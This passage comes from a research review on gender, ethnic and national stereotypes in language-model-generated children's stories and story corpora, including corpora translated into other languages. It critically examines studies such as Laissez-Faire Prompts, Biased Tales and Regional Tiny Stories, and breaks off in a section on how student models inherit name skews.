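To find out whether readers see the same differences, three people compared 50 pairs of stories, each with one for a daughter and one for a son. For each pair they judged which story had more agency, communion, ability, career or family content. They agreed with one another fairly well. Muthukumarana and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between these judgements and the word counts:

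| Quality | Correlation with word counts |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.12 |
| Ability | 0.04 |

Only the communion figure is clearly above zero. When readers noticed more warmth in one story of a pair, that story usually had more communion words too. The agency word counts were a poor guide to what readers noticed. A girl who climbs a mountain to fetch medicine shows plenty of agency, even if no word in the story is on the agency list.

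The readers were all aged 18 to 25, with engineering backgrounds and Sinhala as their first language, so other readers might judge differently. Fifty pairs is also a small sample. A language model's judgements of the same pairs agreed only weakly with the readers' judgements, so it could not replace them.

The communion finding is therefore the strongest. Models write somewhat warmer, more sociable stories for daughters, and the word counts measure something that readers also recognise. The agency finding is narrower, because sons' stories reliably contain more words from the agency list, but this doesn't necessarily mean their heroes do more. The study also doesn't separate the recipient from the hero. If sons' stories more often have male heroes, the difference could come from how models write about boys rather than from adjusting to a boy listener.

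The researchers also looked inside one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for the source of the difference. As a model processes text, each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. A simple classifier could tell from the activations at the end of the prompt whether the child was a son or a daughter, with at least 99.75% accuracy. The researchers then swapped those activations between matching son and daughter prompts. If the activations controlled the stereotype, the son's story should have become more like a daughter's.

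The swap had no reliable effect in any of the 12 comparisons, which covered three layers and used random changes of the same size as a control. The test was precise enough to rule out a full reversal. Without any swap, sons' stories from this model had 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per 1,000 than daughters' stories, and none of the 95% intervals came close to reversing those differences. No single place tested therefore accounts for the whole difference. But the word for the child's gender was still in the prompt, where the model could use it again for every word of the story, so the result does not show that the swapped information has no effect.

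These findings have no human baseline. Human-written material for children has comparable stereotypes; *Sexist textbooks* (Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd, 2024) found women and girls portrayed as more passive and more closely tied to the home in 1,255 school textbooks from 34 countries. But those textbooks were not written for one particular child. Rooein and colleagues' finding that generated stories give more attention to girls' looks than to boys' also lacks a human baseline. To learn whether models exaggerate what parents do, researchers would have to give parents the same request, half for a daughter and half for a son, and count the same words in their stories.

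## Ethnicity, nationality and place in generated stories

Open prompts, which name no ethnic group or country, leave the characters' identities up to the model. Researchers have studied these mainly through stories about adults and school pupils. When a prompt does name a group or country, as when a parent writes "I am an Asian father", the model can use that information in different ways. Researchers have studied these prompts mainly through bedtime stories.

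### Who appears when the prompt names no group

The largest body of evidence on open prompts is Shieh and colleagues' Laissez-Faire Prompts dataset of 500,000 short stories about Americans. Half of the 100 prompts describe people with no difference in power, such as a student who excels in science class or two people on a date. The other half add someone who needs help, such as a struggling student whom the first student mentors. The researchers inferred race from first names and used the first half to measure omission.

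The share of White characters ranged from 71.0% in GPT-3.5's school stories to 84.1% in PaLM 2's stories about friends, siblings and couples. No other group exceeded 13.2% for any model and subject. Minority groups' median representation ratios relative to the US population ranged from 0.22 (Middle Eastern and North African characters in work stories) to 0.66 (Pacific Islanders in work stories). Both figures depend on names from Wikipedia biographies, which are the weakest part of the data. The overall finding of underrepresentation is much more reliable, since it held for every minority group.

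Stories seldom say that a character is white. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, in *We Don't Talk About That*, found that models writing in English and Swedish often treat dominant identities as the default, so a name may be the only clue to a character's identity. In *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), some prompts leave identity open, while others require the story to state the protagonist's gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. Researchers then don't have to infer these details, but asking for them may change whom the model writes about.

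### Who helps and who needs help

Minority characters become much more common when a story needs someone to be helped. Shieh and colleagues measure this with a subordination ratio:

R = share of a group among helped characters / share of that group among helpers

A ratio of 1 means that the group is equally common in both roles. The counts of individual names in the school stories show the pattern most directly. Each column covers 75,000 stories from all five models:

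| Name | Excels, no one to help | Star student who helps | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Maria is the struggling student in 18% of the stories and the star student in 0.5%, a ratio of 37. Sarah's ratio is 0.54. In one Claude 2.0 story, John tutors Maria in Spanish, even though she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her native language. But most of the stories with a struggling Maria are set in other classes, since the prompt about a foreign-language class produced only 5,000 stories.

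PaLM 2, unlike the other models, wrote Amari and Priya as star students more often than as struggling ones. The imbalance was also much smaller in stories about friends, siblings and couples, where Maria received help 2,439 times and gave it 1,561 times.

The paper's largest ratios, which exceed 1,000, are less informative than they look because a few stories can change them greatly. In a later summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. Two more stories with Juan as the star would have cut the ratio to 460, though the bias would have been practically the same. It is safer to say that Juan was the struggling student in about 9% of Claude's 15,000 stories and almost never the star.

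The wording of the prompts could also have contributed. In the phrase "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", the word "American" describes only the helper, so a model might give the other student a foreign background simply for contrast.

Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues tested this explanation in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (2026). They first searched the same 500,000 stories for characters with a stated nationality other than American. In the stories with a helper, 8,919 of these characters were being helped and 145 were helping. This ratio of 61.5 to 1 is partly due to the prompt, which had already made the helper American. They then had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, write 292,500 new stories in which the helper came from each of 195 countries in turn.

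When the helper was from the United States, the helped character came from another country in 21 of 1,500 stories (1.4%), compared with 151 of 291,000 (0.05%) for the other 194 countries together. If models favoured whichever country the prompt named, foreigners in need of help should have appeared in stories from every country. Immigration alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because Canada and Australia also have many immigrants, and no country other than the United States had more than six such stories.

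The newer model wrote foreigners in need of help less than half as often as the older models did, at 1.4% compared with 3.6% when the older models' stories with no helper are excluded. The researchers conclude that the change of model made little difference because they compare the 1.4% with 1.8%, the older models' figure with those stories included.

### Each country has its usual role

The role a foreign character played in the older stories depended heavily on the country. Nguyen and colleagues worked out how each country's characters were distributed over 150 possible roles, made up of 50 neutral characters, 50 helpers and 50 people being helped. They then grouped countries with similar distributions. They report the entropy of each group in bits, and raising 2 to that power gives an effective number of roles, which works like the effective number of names:

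| Countries | Most common role | Share | Effective number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee mentored by a software developer | 59.3% | 6.7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Doctor's patient | 57.5% | 7.5 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Nurse's patient | 50.5% | 7.8 |
| France, Italy, Japan, Brazil and ten others | Friend learning a life skill | 19.5% | 19.3 |
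| Mexico, China, Venezuela and four others | Pupil struggling in a foreign-language class | 17.7% | 25.3 |

Most characters from Haiti or Kenya were patients. In one story, an American cardiologist saves an unnamed girl in a "makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala". Characters from France or Italy were more often friends or partners. Foreign helpers were rare. Of the nationalities mentioned for them, 42% were Italian, and all but two of the stories with Italian helpers were about teaching someone to cook Italian food.

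When the neutral stories mentioned another country, they usually referred to something like a cuisine, language or destination (11,620 mentions) rather than a character (210 mentions). A corpus built from prompts like these could mention dozens of countries but include few characters from them.

### An early test with children's stories

Most of these stories are about American adults and pupils, and they are not written for small children. Priyanshu and Vijay (2024), in *The Silent Curriculum*, did request children's stories, but on a much smaller scale. They used GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the experiment had several steps:

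1. Each model listed ethnic groups and 20 typical occupations for each. The Asian list included software engineer, and the Black list included gospel singer.
2. The model wrote a story of under 100 words about a child who grows up to have each occupation. The prompt did not state the child's ethnicity but required a name and a place.
3. The same model then labelled the ethnicity that the name and the place suggested.

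Priyanshu and Vijay first told two models to avoid generic names and embrace diversity, but both models called nearly every child Sophie or Lily. They then added to the prompt that the protagonist was a boy, and the names became far more varied. The software engineer was often Arjun from Bangalore, the robotics engineer was Hiro from Tokyo, and the coffee grower had a name like Mateo. Asian, White, Hispanic and Black children were common, while Middle Eastern and Native American children were rare.

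The two models' ethnic patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.86 for names and 0.87 for places, where 1 means identical proportions. This is limited evidence of agreement, because two models can score this high even when their most and least common groups differ. For example, the similarity would also be 0.86 if one model's heroes were 50% Asian, 30% White, 15% Hispanic and 5% Black, and the other's were 30% Asian, 50% White, 5% Hispanic and 15% Black. The researchers repeated the experiment only three times, and the models supplied both the stereotyped occupations and the ethnic labels. The study is best read as an early sign that occupations can bring ethnic stereotypes into children's stories, but both models are now long out of date.

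Newer models still make such associations. For the StereoTales dataset, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected more than 650,000 open-ended stories from 23 models in ten languages. They found over 1,500 pairings of social characteristics that occurred more often than expected. Because a frequent pairing isn't necessarily harmful, they also had people and models rate how harmful the pairings were. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He’s tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, describe familiar racial storylines in four current chatbots, but their newspaper article is based on only 112 prompts.

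### Bedtime stories for parents who name a group

*Biased Tales*, a collection of generated bedtime stories by Rooein and colleagues, is the fullest study of prompts that name a group. A typical prompt was "I am an asian parent. Write a bedtime story for my daughter." The parent was a mother, father or parent, and the child was a daughter, son or child. Some prompts gave only these two details, while others added one of 28 nationalities, six ethnicities or six religions. GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral each wrote five stories for each of the 369 prompts, 5,535 in total, or 5,531 without the four that were not in English.

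Two people, one Italian and one Romanian, annotated 1,000 stories for the protagonist's attributes and the setting. GPT-4o annotated the rest, including most of the stories it had written. To check the lists of attributes, the researchers converted them into numerical representations of meaning and compared them. The similarity was 84.5% between the two people's lists and 75.5% between the people's lists and GPT-4o's. These scores measure closeness in meaning, not the rate of agreement, so two lists of pleasant qualities would score fairly high even if no item matched.

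In the best-known result, attributes describing appearance were 55.26% more common for girls than for boys. Physical attributes made up 12.7% of all attributes in the collection. If the increase applies to that share, and stories for a "child" fall in the middle, about 10% of boys' attributes and 15% of girls' were physical. Words such as "flower", "garden" and "love" were associated with daughters, and "wisdom" and "dragon" with sons, though none of these links was strong.

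Ethnicity had a much larger effect, especially on where the story took place. Each row below covers 135 stories:

| Parent's ethnicity in the prompt | Desert | Forest, hills or other greenery | Magical place | Mountains | In a village |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 1.5% | 66.7% | 25.9% | 0.7% | 53.3% |
| Asian | 0% | 50.4% | 20.7% | 28.1% | 80.0% |
| European-American | 0% | 49.6% | 40.7% | 7.4% | 65.2% |
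| Latino | 0.7% | 43.7% | 13.3% | 37.0% | 87.4% |
| Middle-Eastern | 76.3% | 1.5% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 48.9% |
| White | 0% | 22.2% | 74.1% | 2.2% | 19.3% |

About five in seven of the generated stories for children of Middle-Eastern parents are set in the desert, while most of those for children of white parents are set in enchanted lands that belong to no country.

"White" and "European-American" describe largely the same people, but their rows are very different, so the models seem to respond to the wording as well as to the group. "European-American" resembles the names of the minority groups, which may prompt the models to write about ancestry as they do for those groups.

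Naming a specific country often made the stock setting less common. The desert appeared in 76.3% of stories for "Middle-Eastern" parents, but in 60.7% for Egyptian, 41.5% for Iraqi and 15.6% for Iranian parents. However, 134 of the 135 stories for Tajik parents were set in the mountains. Tajikistan is very mountainous, so the setting is accurate, but it gives Tajik children very little variety.

Village settings are limited evidence of ethnic stereotyping, because villages are a convention of bedtime stories and the models use them for rich Western countries too. Stories for Japanese parents were set in a village 82% of the time and never in a city, which is unrealistic for Japan, but stories for German parents were set in a village 78% of the time and in a city only 0.7% of the time.

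### Words and names that stand for a group

Rooein and colleagues also looked for words associated with each group, using the correlation between the presence of a word and the group in the prompt. Their percentages are easy to misread as shares of stories. For a word that appears in a fraction P₁ of one group's stories and P₀ of all the others,

r = (P₁ − P₀) · √(q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)))

where *q* is the group's share of the stories and *p* is the share of all stories that contain the word. With six ethnicities of equal size and a word that never occurs outside one of them, this can be rearranged to

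P₁ = 6r² / (5 + r²)

"Desert" has a correlation of 87% with Middle-Eastern ethnicity, which would mean it appeared in about 79% of those stories. The separate annotation of settings gives nearly the same figure, 76.3%.

Some of the published correlations do not fit together well. "Ling" has a 53% correlation with Asian parents when the models are combined, but 36% for GPT-4o, and it is not among the top words for the other two models. A combined figure should not be higher than the highest figure for a single model. The ranking of words is therefore more reliable than their exact percentages.

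When prompts gave a nationality, "carpet" and "ancient" were associated with Middle Eastern parents and "dragon" with Asian ones. The word most strongly associated with the Middle East was "city", at 40%, which is consistent with 46% of the Iraqi stories being set in a city. Among the nationality groups, "forest" was most strongly associated with Asia, although Rooein and colleagues describe it as a European and American word.

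Names indicate a group even more quickly. Ling and Mei were the top two words for Asian parents. Both are Chinese names, though "Asian" also covers families from India, Japan, the Philippines and many other places. When prompts specified a nationality, the models did produce some other names, such as Linh from GPT-4o and Rohan from Llama 3.

The name Luna was associated with South American, North American and European parents, and with atheists, so it is a weak indicator of any one group. Lily was associated with white and Christian parents, although many Lilys would be classified as Asian under the American name statistics discussed earlier.

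Kofi was the word most strongly associated with African-American parents. It is an Akan name, from Ghana and Ivory Coast, traditionally given to a boy born on a Friday. Some African-American families choose Akan names, so an occasional Kofi would be unremarkable, but the correlation for all models combined implies that the name would appear in about a third of these stories. The separate correlations for the three models imply 40% to 61%.

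Llama 3 seems to have placed many African-American families in Africa, although the parents had asked for a story for an American child. Its top words for these parents included "Africa" and the Akan names Kofi, Akua and Kwame. The older models that Shieh and colleagues studied used Jamal, a name more typical of Black Americans, though usually for a character who was being helped.

### Whether the story reveals the parent's ethnicity

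To look for differences beyond single words, Rooein and colleagues used a classifier to infer a prompt's contents from the resulting story. They represented each story as a list of word weights, with high weights for words frequent in that story but rare in others. They trained the classifier, a small neural network, on four-fifths of the stories and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until every story had been tested. It identified the parent's ethnicity correctly 85.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for always guessing the same one of the six ethnicities.

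The classifier could often have relied on direct mentions of the identity in the prompt, because the researchers removed only "girl", "boy" and "child" from the texts. In a sample of 100 stories, 91 openings referred to that identity. The classifier could also have used names such as Ling and Kofi. The result therefore does not show that 85% of the stories are stereotyped.

The reassuringly low accuracy for religion, 42.9%, is probably an error. "Allah" has a correlation of 86% with Muslim parents, so those stories should be easy to recognise. The baseline is also wrong. With six religions of equal size, the best constant guess should be right 16.7% of the time, as it is for ethnicity, but the paper reports 30.9%. That is exactly the figure that would result if the 4,725 stories whose prompts gave no religion were divided among three of the six. Most of the labels the classifier had to predict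 would then have been unrelated to the stories.

The nationality data seem to have the same problem. The published percentages for American, British and Italian parents fit totals of 720 stories each, although the prompts account for only 135. This affects the reported accuracy of 73.2% for groups of nationalities. It could also explain why stories for Italian parents varied the most, since that group would include stories written for many other kinds of family. The ethnicity result does not depend on these labels.

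Even a perfect classifier could not separate stereotyping from doing what the parent asked. A parent who mentions being Asian probably expects it to affect the story in some way. If the classifier's accuracy fell to 16.7%, the stories would not reflect that part of the request.

### Cultural relevance or stereotype

Those who favour cultural detail can point out that a story without it is not neutral. In the sample of 100, the nine stories whose openings did not mention the family's background were mostly set in British or American culture, whatever the prompt had said. A model that ignored ethnicity would therefore give an Ethiopian family an English fairy tale. Rooein and colleagues worry about young children's openness, but it also makes children receptive to positive models from their own culture. On this view, a grandmother's recipe or a familiar festival makes the child feel that the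 story is for them.

The case against cultural detail is that it replaces personality. The attributes most associated with African-American protagonists were "heritage", "proud" and "connected", and for Jewish protagonists they were "heritage" and "tradition". For white protagonists they were the personality traits "friendly", "helpful" and "empathetic". The African-American and Jewish children are thus presented more as representatives of a people than as individuals. A story that is always about tradition has less room for a Jewish girl who loves trains or is afraid of the dark.

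The strongest examples of this emphasis on heritage are minorities who live in Western countries, although Rooein and colleagues describe it as a contrast between Western and non-Western children. For nationalities, the links between groups and attributes were weak, at 10% or less. African protagonists were slightly more often "wise" and European ones "friendly". The emphasis on heritage is therefore better documented for ethnic and religious labels than for nationalities.

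A story about ancestors is harmless until it is repeated so often that it defines what such a child can be. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) found a similar lack of variety in other texts. ChatGPT's descriptions of African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its descriptions of White Americans. A later version of that paper, *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024), cites psychological studies in which people who saw a group as varied were less prejudiced against it.

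Accurate local details, such as food and trees, can also hide a lack of variety in plot. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write 50 stories for each of 236 countries from a one-line prompt, and reported that the same kind of narrative recurs across cultures.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a story can be recognisable without being stereotyped. Suppose a model knows ten details that fit a Middle-Eastern family, such as a seaside town, a pomegranate tree or a cousin's wedding, and uses each one independently in 20% of its stories. The chance that a story has at least one of them is

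1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The models in *Biased Tales* made Middle-Eastern families recognisable by setting three-quarters of their stories in a desert. A reader could also recognise about 89% of a more varied set of stories, in which no single detail appeared in more than a fifth, if those details never appeared in other families' stories. An accuracy score doesn't measure this difference, so a study also has to measure how varied the stories are within each group.

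Variety does not guarantee accuracy. Ten different Ghanaian names would be more varied than Kofi alone, but they would still be a strange default for African-American children. Families from the group are more likely than a classifier to notice this, but the two annotators of *Biased Tales* came from Italy and Romania. Parents within a group will also disagree. One Iranian father in Los Angeles may want a tale his grandmother could have told, and another may want a story about a girl named Shirin who builds a rocket.

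## Stories in other languages: what translation carries over

The stories in *Biased Tales* were in English even when the parent in the prompt was Iranian or Japanese. Developers can build a corpus like TinyStories in another language by translating an existing corpus or by having a model write new stories in that language.

A translation program usually respells a name in the new script, so Tim is still Tim in Arabic. Every name keeps its share of the corpus, and the effective number of names stays the same. The representation ratio changes, though, because different children will hear the stories. Suppose 5% of the girls in an English corpus have a certain name, compared with 0.5% of girls in the American birth register and 0.01% in the Egyptian one. The ratio is 10 for the original and 500 for the Arabic translation. Food, festivals and places also carry over. A family that bakes a pie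 for Thanksgiving in the original still does so in the translation, and Eid appears only if it was already in the English story.

New stories can have local names from the start, but they also bring in the generator's habits and mistakes in that language.

### English names in Arabic stories

Boughorbel, Parvez and Hawasly (2024), in *Improving Language Models Trained on Translated Data*, tried translation first and then added new stories. They translated about two million TinyStories into Arabic with NLLB-3B, a free model that runs on a single graphics card. They chose it to imitate the medium-quality translation that developers can afford at this scale. They then trained seven student models, with 1 to 33 million parameters, on the translated stories.

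The researchers focused on two faults in the Arabic translations. The dialogue kept its English order, with "said Tim" after the quotation, whereas Arabic puts the verb and the speaker first. The names also stayed English, and they report that a student model trained on these stories could write only about characters with such names. They give no count, so "only" may be an impression from reading the output.

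To correct both faults, they had Command R+, a much larger model that writes good Arabic, generate 20,000 new stories using the TinyStories prompt with Arabic nouns, verbs and adjectives. This cost $100 and added about 1% to the training data. One student model trained on the translated stories for a full pass, then on the new ones.

The order of training probably matters, because training on the new stories last gives them far more influence. If they had been mixed evenly with the old ones, a model that matched the mixture would use the new stories' names in about 1% of its output. The researchers left the mixed version for future work.

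GPT-4 scored the student models' continuations of 44 story openings out of 10:

| Student model | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million parameters, translations only | 6.83 | 7.01 | 7.20 |
| The same model after the new stories | 7.08 | 7.21 | 7.26 |
| 28 million parameters, translations only | 6.80 | 7.32 | 7.28 |

The gains are small, and the 28-million-parameter model still did slightly better on creativity and consistency without any new stories. The scores also don't measure culture. The openings were translated from English, and the published example already has a girl called Jenny cooking with her grandmother, so the heroine's name doesn't come from the student model.

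The evidence about names comes from a student model's internal activations. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of context and makes certain next tokens more or less likely. The researchers scored how strongly each feature promoted the names on two lists of 600 common first names, one English and one Arabic. Before the extra training, more features favoured English names, some by at least 2 points. Afterwards, only one feature had a gap that large. One feature that responds to the Arabic for "is called" now favoured Arabic names.

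This is good but indirect evidence that the new stories changed how the model chooses names. The researchers analysed a different student model from the one they scored, and did not count the names in either model's stories. The features also don't show whether the Arabic names are varied. If Command R+ has a default name, the student model could have replaced Tim with that.

The researchers print only one new story, in which a boy called Ahmed hates the rain, makes an umbrella with his mother and loses it in the wind. Only his name places him in the Arab world.

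### Higher scores for new stories in Hindi and Bengali

In *Regional Tiny Stories*, Patil, Inamdar and colleagues (2025) compared translated and new stories on a much larger scale. They first removed duplicates, which made up 15% of the 2.1 million training stories in TinyStories. One of the repeated stories is about Lily and Ben in a park, and another is about Sara and her cat, also called Lily. They translated the remaining stories into Hindi and Bengali, and had GPT-4o-mini write 2.2 million new ones in each language.

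They then trained student models of the same size, 54 million parameters, on each kind of data. GPT-4o scored 3,000 stories from each model out of 10:

| Training data | Context | Completeness | Creativity | Fluency | Grammar | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, translated | 6.18 | 5.81 | 5.94 | 6.60 | 7.44 | 6.39 |
| Hindi, new | 7.73 | 7.78 | 7.81 | 8.55 | 8.91 | 8.16 |
| Bengali, translated | 6.88 | 6.60 | 6.46 | 7.34 | 8.12 | 7.08 |
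| Bengali, new | 7.51 | 7.65 | 7.69 | 8.42 | 8.82 | 8.02 |

The new stories scored higher than the translated ones on every measure, but none of the measures covers culture. A story about Tim and Lily in flawless Hindi could get full marks. Patil and colleagues had a language model check 1,000 translated stories per language for several qualities, including cultural appropriateness, but their comparison with the new stories has no score for it.

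They suggest that foreign names, unnatural phrasing and noise from translation may have lowered the scores, but they did not test these explanations separately. The new stories also came from a different generator, were for children aged five to seven instead of three or four, and had a limit of 350 to 500 words, about twice the length of a typical TinyStory or more. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about translation in general and no evidence about the effect of names.

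Choosing a prompt by such scores can also remove local culture. Patil and colleagues tried a prompt that referred to the Panchatantra, an old Indian collection of animal fables, and to Tenali Raman, a court poet famous in folk tales for his wit. They chose a plainer prompt because it best balanced efficiency with quality, which they defined as completeness, grammar, fluency and creativity. They might have chosen differently if they had also scored cultural detail.

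The new stories have Indian names, but Rahul may be a new default. He is the hero of a Bengali training story, a Bengali story by a student model and a Hindi story that GPT-4o wrote for comparison. The other named heroes in the samples are Mohan, Shubho and Rimi. A count of names in the full dataset, which is public, would show whether Rahul is a default.

Standard measures of variety can be even less reliable outside English. Patil and colleagues compared ten pairs of Bengali stories with ROUGE, which measures shared words, and every pair scored exactly zero. They attribute this to the richness of Bengali grammar, but the pair they print shares several words, including those for "one day" and "little", so the software more likely discarded the Bengali script. A developer who trusted these scores would miss any repetition between the stories, even if every hero had the same name.

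### What new stories get wrong about food, festivals and places

People who know a place can find mistakes that these scores miss. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) is a study of general stories, not children's stories, with readers from across India. In its first part, volunteers discussed English stories that GPT-4 had set in their home regions. The mistakes they found included stalls selling chicken near the Golden Temple in Amritsar, where serving meat would violate religious custom. A wedding in Kolkata had *rangoli*, a general Indian term for decorative floor art, instead of the Bengali *alpana*. In another example, a boy rode a camel into a desert at the edge of Jodhpur, where there is no desert.

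For the main study, six models wrote 540 stories of about 1,000 words in English and 13 Indian languages. Each of 108 annotators read five stories set in a place they knew well. They marked at least one error in 88% of the stories and an average of 5.4 errors per story. These counts include errors of grammar, spelling and logic as well as cultural errors. Only one annotator judged each story.

Errors were 56% more common in stories in Indian languages with a moderate amount of digital text than in the English stories, and about four times as common in stories in Indian languages with little. Much of the increase was in language mistakes. But cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

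This doesn't mean that the models knew more about culture in those languages, because the stories also included fewer cultural details that could be wrong, such as dishes, clothes and rituals. The median number of these details was 8 lower in the first group of languages and 11 lower in the second. Writing new stories in a local language can therefore produce less local detail than writing them in English.

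Lack of knowledge explains only some of the mistakes. Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked errors into questions, and the models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. The models often answered correctly about facts they had gotten wrong in a story.

### One Gujarati character in many languages

Halder and Mukherjee combined the two methods for their 17-language corpus. They used Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, to generate new stories in seven of the languages, then used Google Translate to put some of the Gujarati stories into the other ten. They chose Gujarati as the source because Sarvam-M wrote it well and rarely mixed in Latin script.

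In one of the Gujarati stories, a character called Natu touches a candle, gets scared and then makes friends with it. His name stays the same in the Assamese, Dogri, Konkani, Maithili, Nepali, Sanskrit, Sindhi and Urdu samples. He is described as a small "gatejar", apparently a word Sarvam-M made up, and most of the translations keep it.

Translation can introduce mistakes. In Gujarati, the candle seems to reassure Natu that it can bear being touched. The Gujarati words can also mean taking a signature, and the candle offers to do that in Nepali, Sanskrit and Urdu. The Urdu version also changes Natu's gender within a few words, using a feminine verb when he steps back and a masculine one when he apologises. A program that counts characters by gender could classify the same character differently depending on the language.

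The stories that Sarvam-M wrote directly in other languages have their own characters. The Telugu sample is about a boy called Raj who finds a map in his grandfather's box, and the Kannada sample has an unnamed butterfly and beetle.

The Gujarati set has a large influence on the corpus because its 12,856 stories and the 47,294 in the ten sets translated from it make up 45% of the total. Suppose 10% of the Gujarati stories have a hero with a certain name, and no other original story does. The name's share would be 1.5% across the seven original sets. Adding the translations would raise it to 4.5%, if the translated stories were typical of the Gujarati ones.

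A Gujarati name may be less out of place in Nepal than Tim, but Urdu- and Sindhi-speaking families, many of them Muslim, have largely different naming traditions. Festivals and food could be out of place in the same way. The prompts used only ideas that Halder and Mukherjee considered culturally neutral, so a dish or a festival appears only if Sarvam-M added it. In the ten translated languages, it appears only if Sarvam-M added it to the Gujarati version.

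The researchers' checks for variety would not detect this repetition, because they compare stories only within a language. Scores also can't be compared between languages. The share of distinct two-word sequences is 0.26 in Santali and 0.55 in Konkani, even though both sets were translated from the same Gujarati source. The difference probably comes mostly from how each language forms and separates words.

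### The language of the prompt and the culture it names

A story can change because the prompt names a different culture or because the language is different, and these two causes are easy to confuse. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* asked GPT-4o-mini for a "potential" story of a given nationality. Without the word "potential", the model usually wrote in the country's language, so comparing nationalities would also have meant comparing languages.

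In *BIASEDTALES-ML*, Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by combining every family with every language. Their 2,916 prompts asked for a bedtime story for a six-year-old and varied the parent's nationality (27 options), religion (6), social class (2) and role (3), and the child's gender (3). Native speakers adapted the prompts into English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Swahili, so a working-class Muslim mother from Egypt, for example, asks for a story for her son in all eight languages. Three small open models each wrote five stories per prompt in each language, for a total of 349,920.

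Every language had the same mix of families, so the families' nationalities can't explain a difference between languages. A larger model listed each story's settings and cultural references, and the adjectives describing its protagonist. Two people checked 800 stories and found that the text at least partly supported about 86% of the listed items, though they relied on translation tools for languages they didn't know well.

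In every language, the two larger models, Qwen-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, used more adjectives about warmth and relationships in stories for girls. Other differences depended on both the model and the language. Qwen used more words about intellect in stories for boys, particularly in Arabic and Russian. Llama used more words about agency in stories for boys, with larger gaps in Japanese and Spanish.

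The researchers compared overall patterns of bias by listing each language's gender gaps and calculating the cosine similarity between the lists. Qwen's patterns were similar across most languages, but Llama's English pattern had low or negative similarity to several others. This suggests that testing Llama only in English would be a poor guide to bias in its stories in other languages.

Low similarity can also come from very small gaps, because cosine similarity does not depend on their size. Suppose the gaps for agency and communion are 0.40 and −0.30 in Spanish, and 0.02 and −0.01 in English. The similarity is 0.98. If the English gaps were −0.01 and 0.02 instead, the similarity would be −0.89, even though each English gap changed by only 0.03.

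Grammatical gender may also affect some models' stories. Llama's adjectives for girls and boys differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Qwen's did not.

The Swahili results are the least reliable. Only 49.3% of the Swahili stories, and 31.3% of those by Llama-3.1-8B, passed an automatic check that they were in the right language. The researchers left out the stories that failed, so the remaining ones may no longer represent every kind of family equally.

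Ouyang and colleagues don't report how much of the variation comes from language and how much from nationality, though their design would allow it. They also don't count names. With invented figures for the share of stories whose hero has an Arabic name, the calculation would look like this:

| Language of the prompt | Egyptian family | Mexican family |
|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 2% |
| Arabic | 90% | 30% |

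Changing the family from Mexican to Egyptian adds 58 points in English and 60 in Arabic. Changing the language from English to Arabic adds 30 points for the Egyptian family and 28 for the Mexican one. In this example, nationality has about twice the effect of language. The stories are public, so researchers could run the same comparison on real names, foods and settings.

*Same Lesson, Different Story* (Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language alone could change much of a story. Four models wrote about 13,000 stories, none specifically for children, from proverbs in their original language and in translation. The moral usually stayed the same, but the characters and settings often changed. An Arabic proverb about a caravan that moves on while dogs bark led to a story about Ahmed crossing a desert, and the German version led to one about a romance writer who ignores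 distractions.

The researchers selected such examples partly because the characters' roles had changed, so the examples don't show how often changes this large occur. Two stories written from the same Arabic prompt would also differ. To isolate the effect of language, a study would have to test whether the Arabic and German stories differ more than two stories written from the same Arabic proverb.

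## What a model trained on synthetic text inherits

The Arabic student model that Boughorbel and colleagues trained on translated stories wrote about characters with English names, so a skew can pass from a corpus to a model trained on it. The student may reproduce the skew unchanged (bias inheritance) or enlarge it (bias amplification). Model collapse is a different problem, in which rare content is lost over repeated rounds of training models on text that other models wrote.

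Suppose 10% of the girls in a corpus are called Lily and a handful are called Ottilie. A student model trained on that corpus has inherited the skew if it calls 10% of its girls Lily, and has amplified it if it calls 15% of them Lily. If the student never writes about an Ottilie, and another model is then trained on its stories, collapse has begun. Ottilie can disappear while Lily's share stays the same, so a study that measures only one of these outcomes may miss the others.

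### How a student learns name shares

During training, a student predicts each token and receives a penalty of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If names follow the words "a girl named" in shares p_i, the average penalty at that point is

−Σ p_i ln q_i

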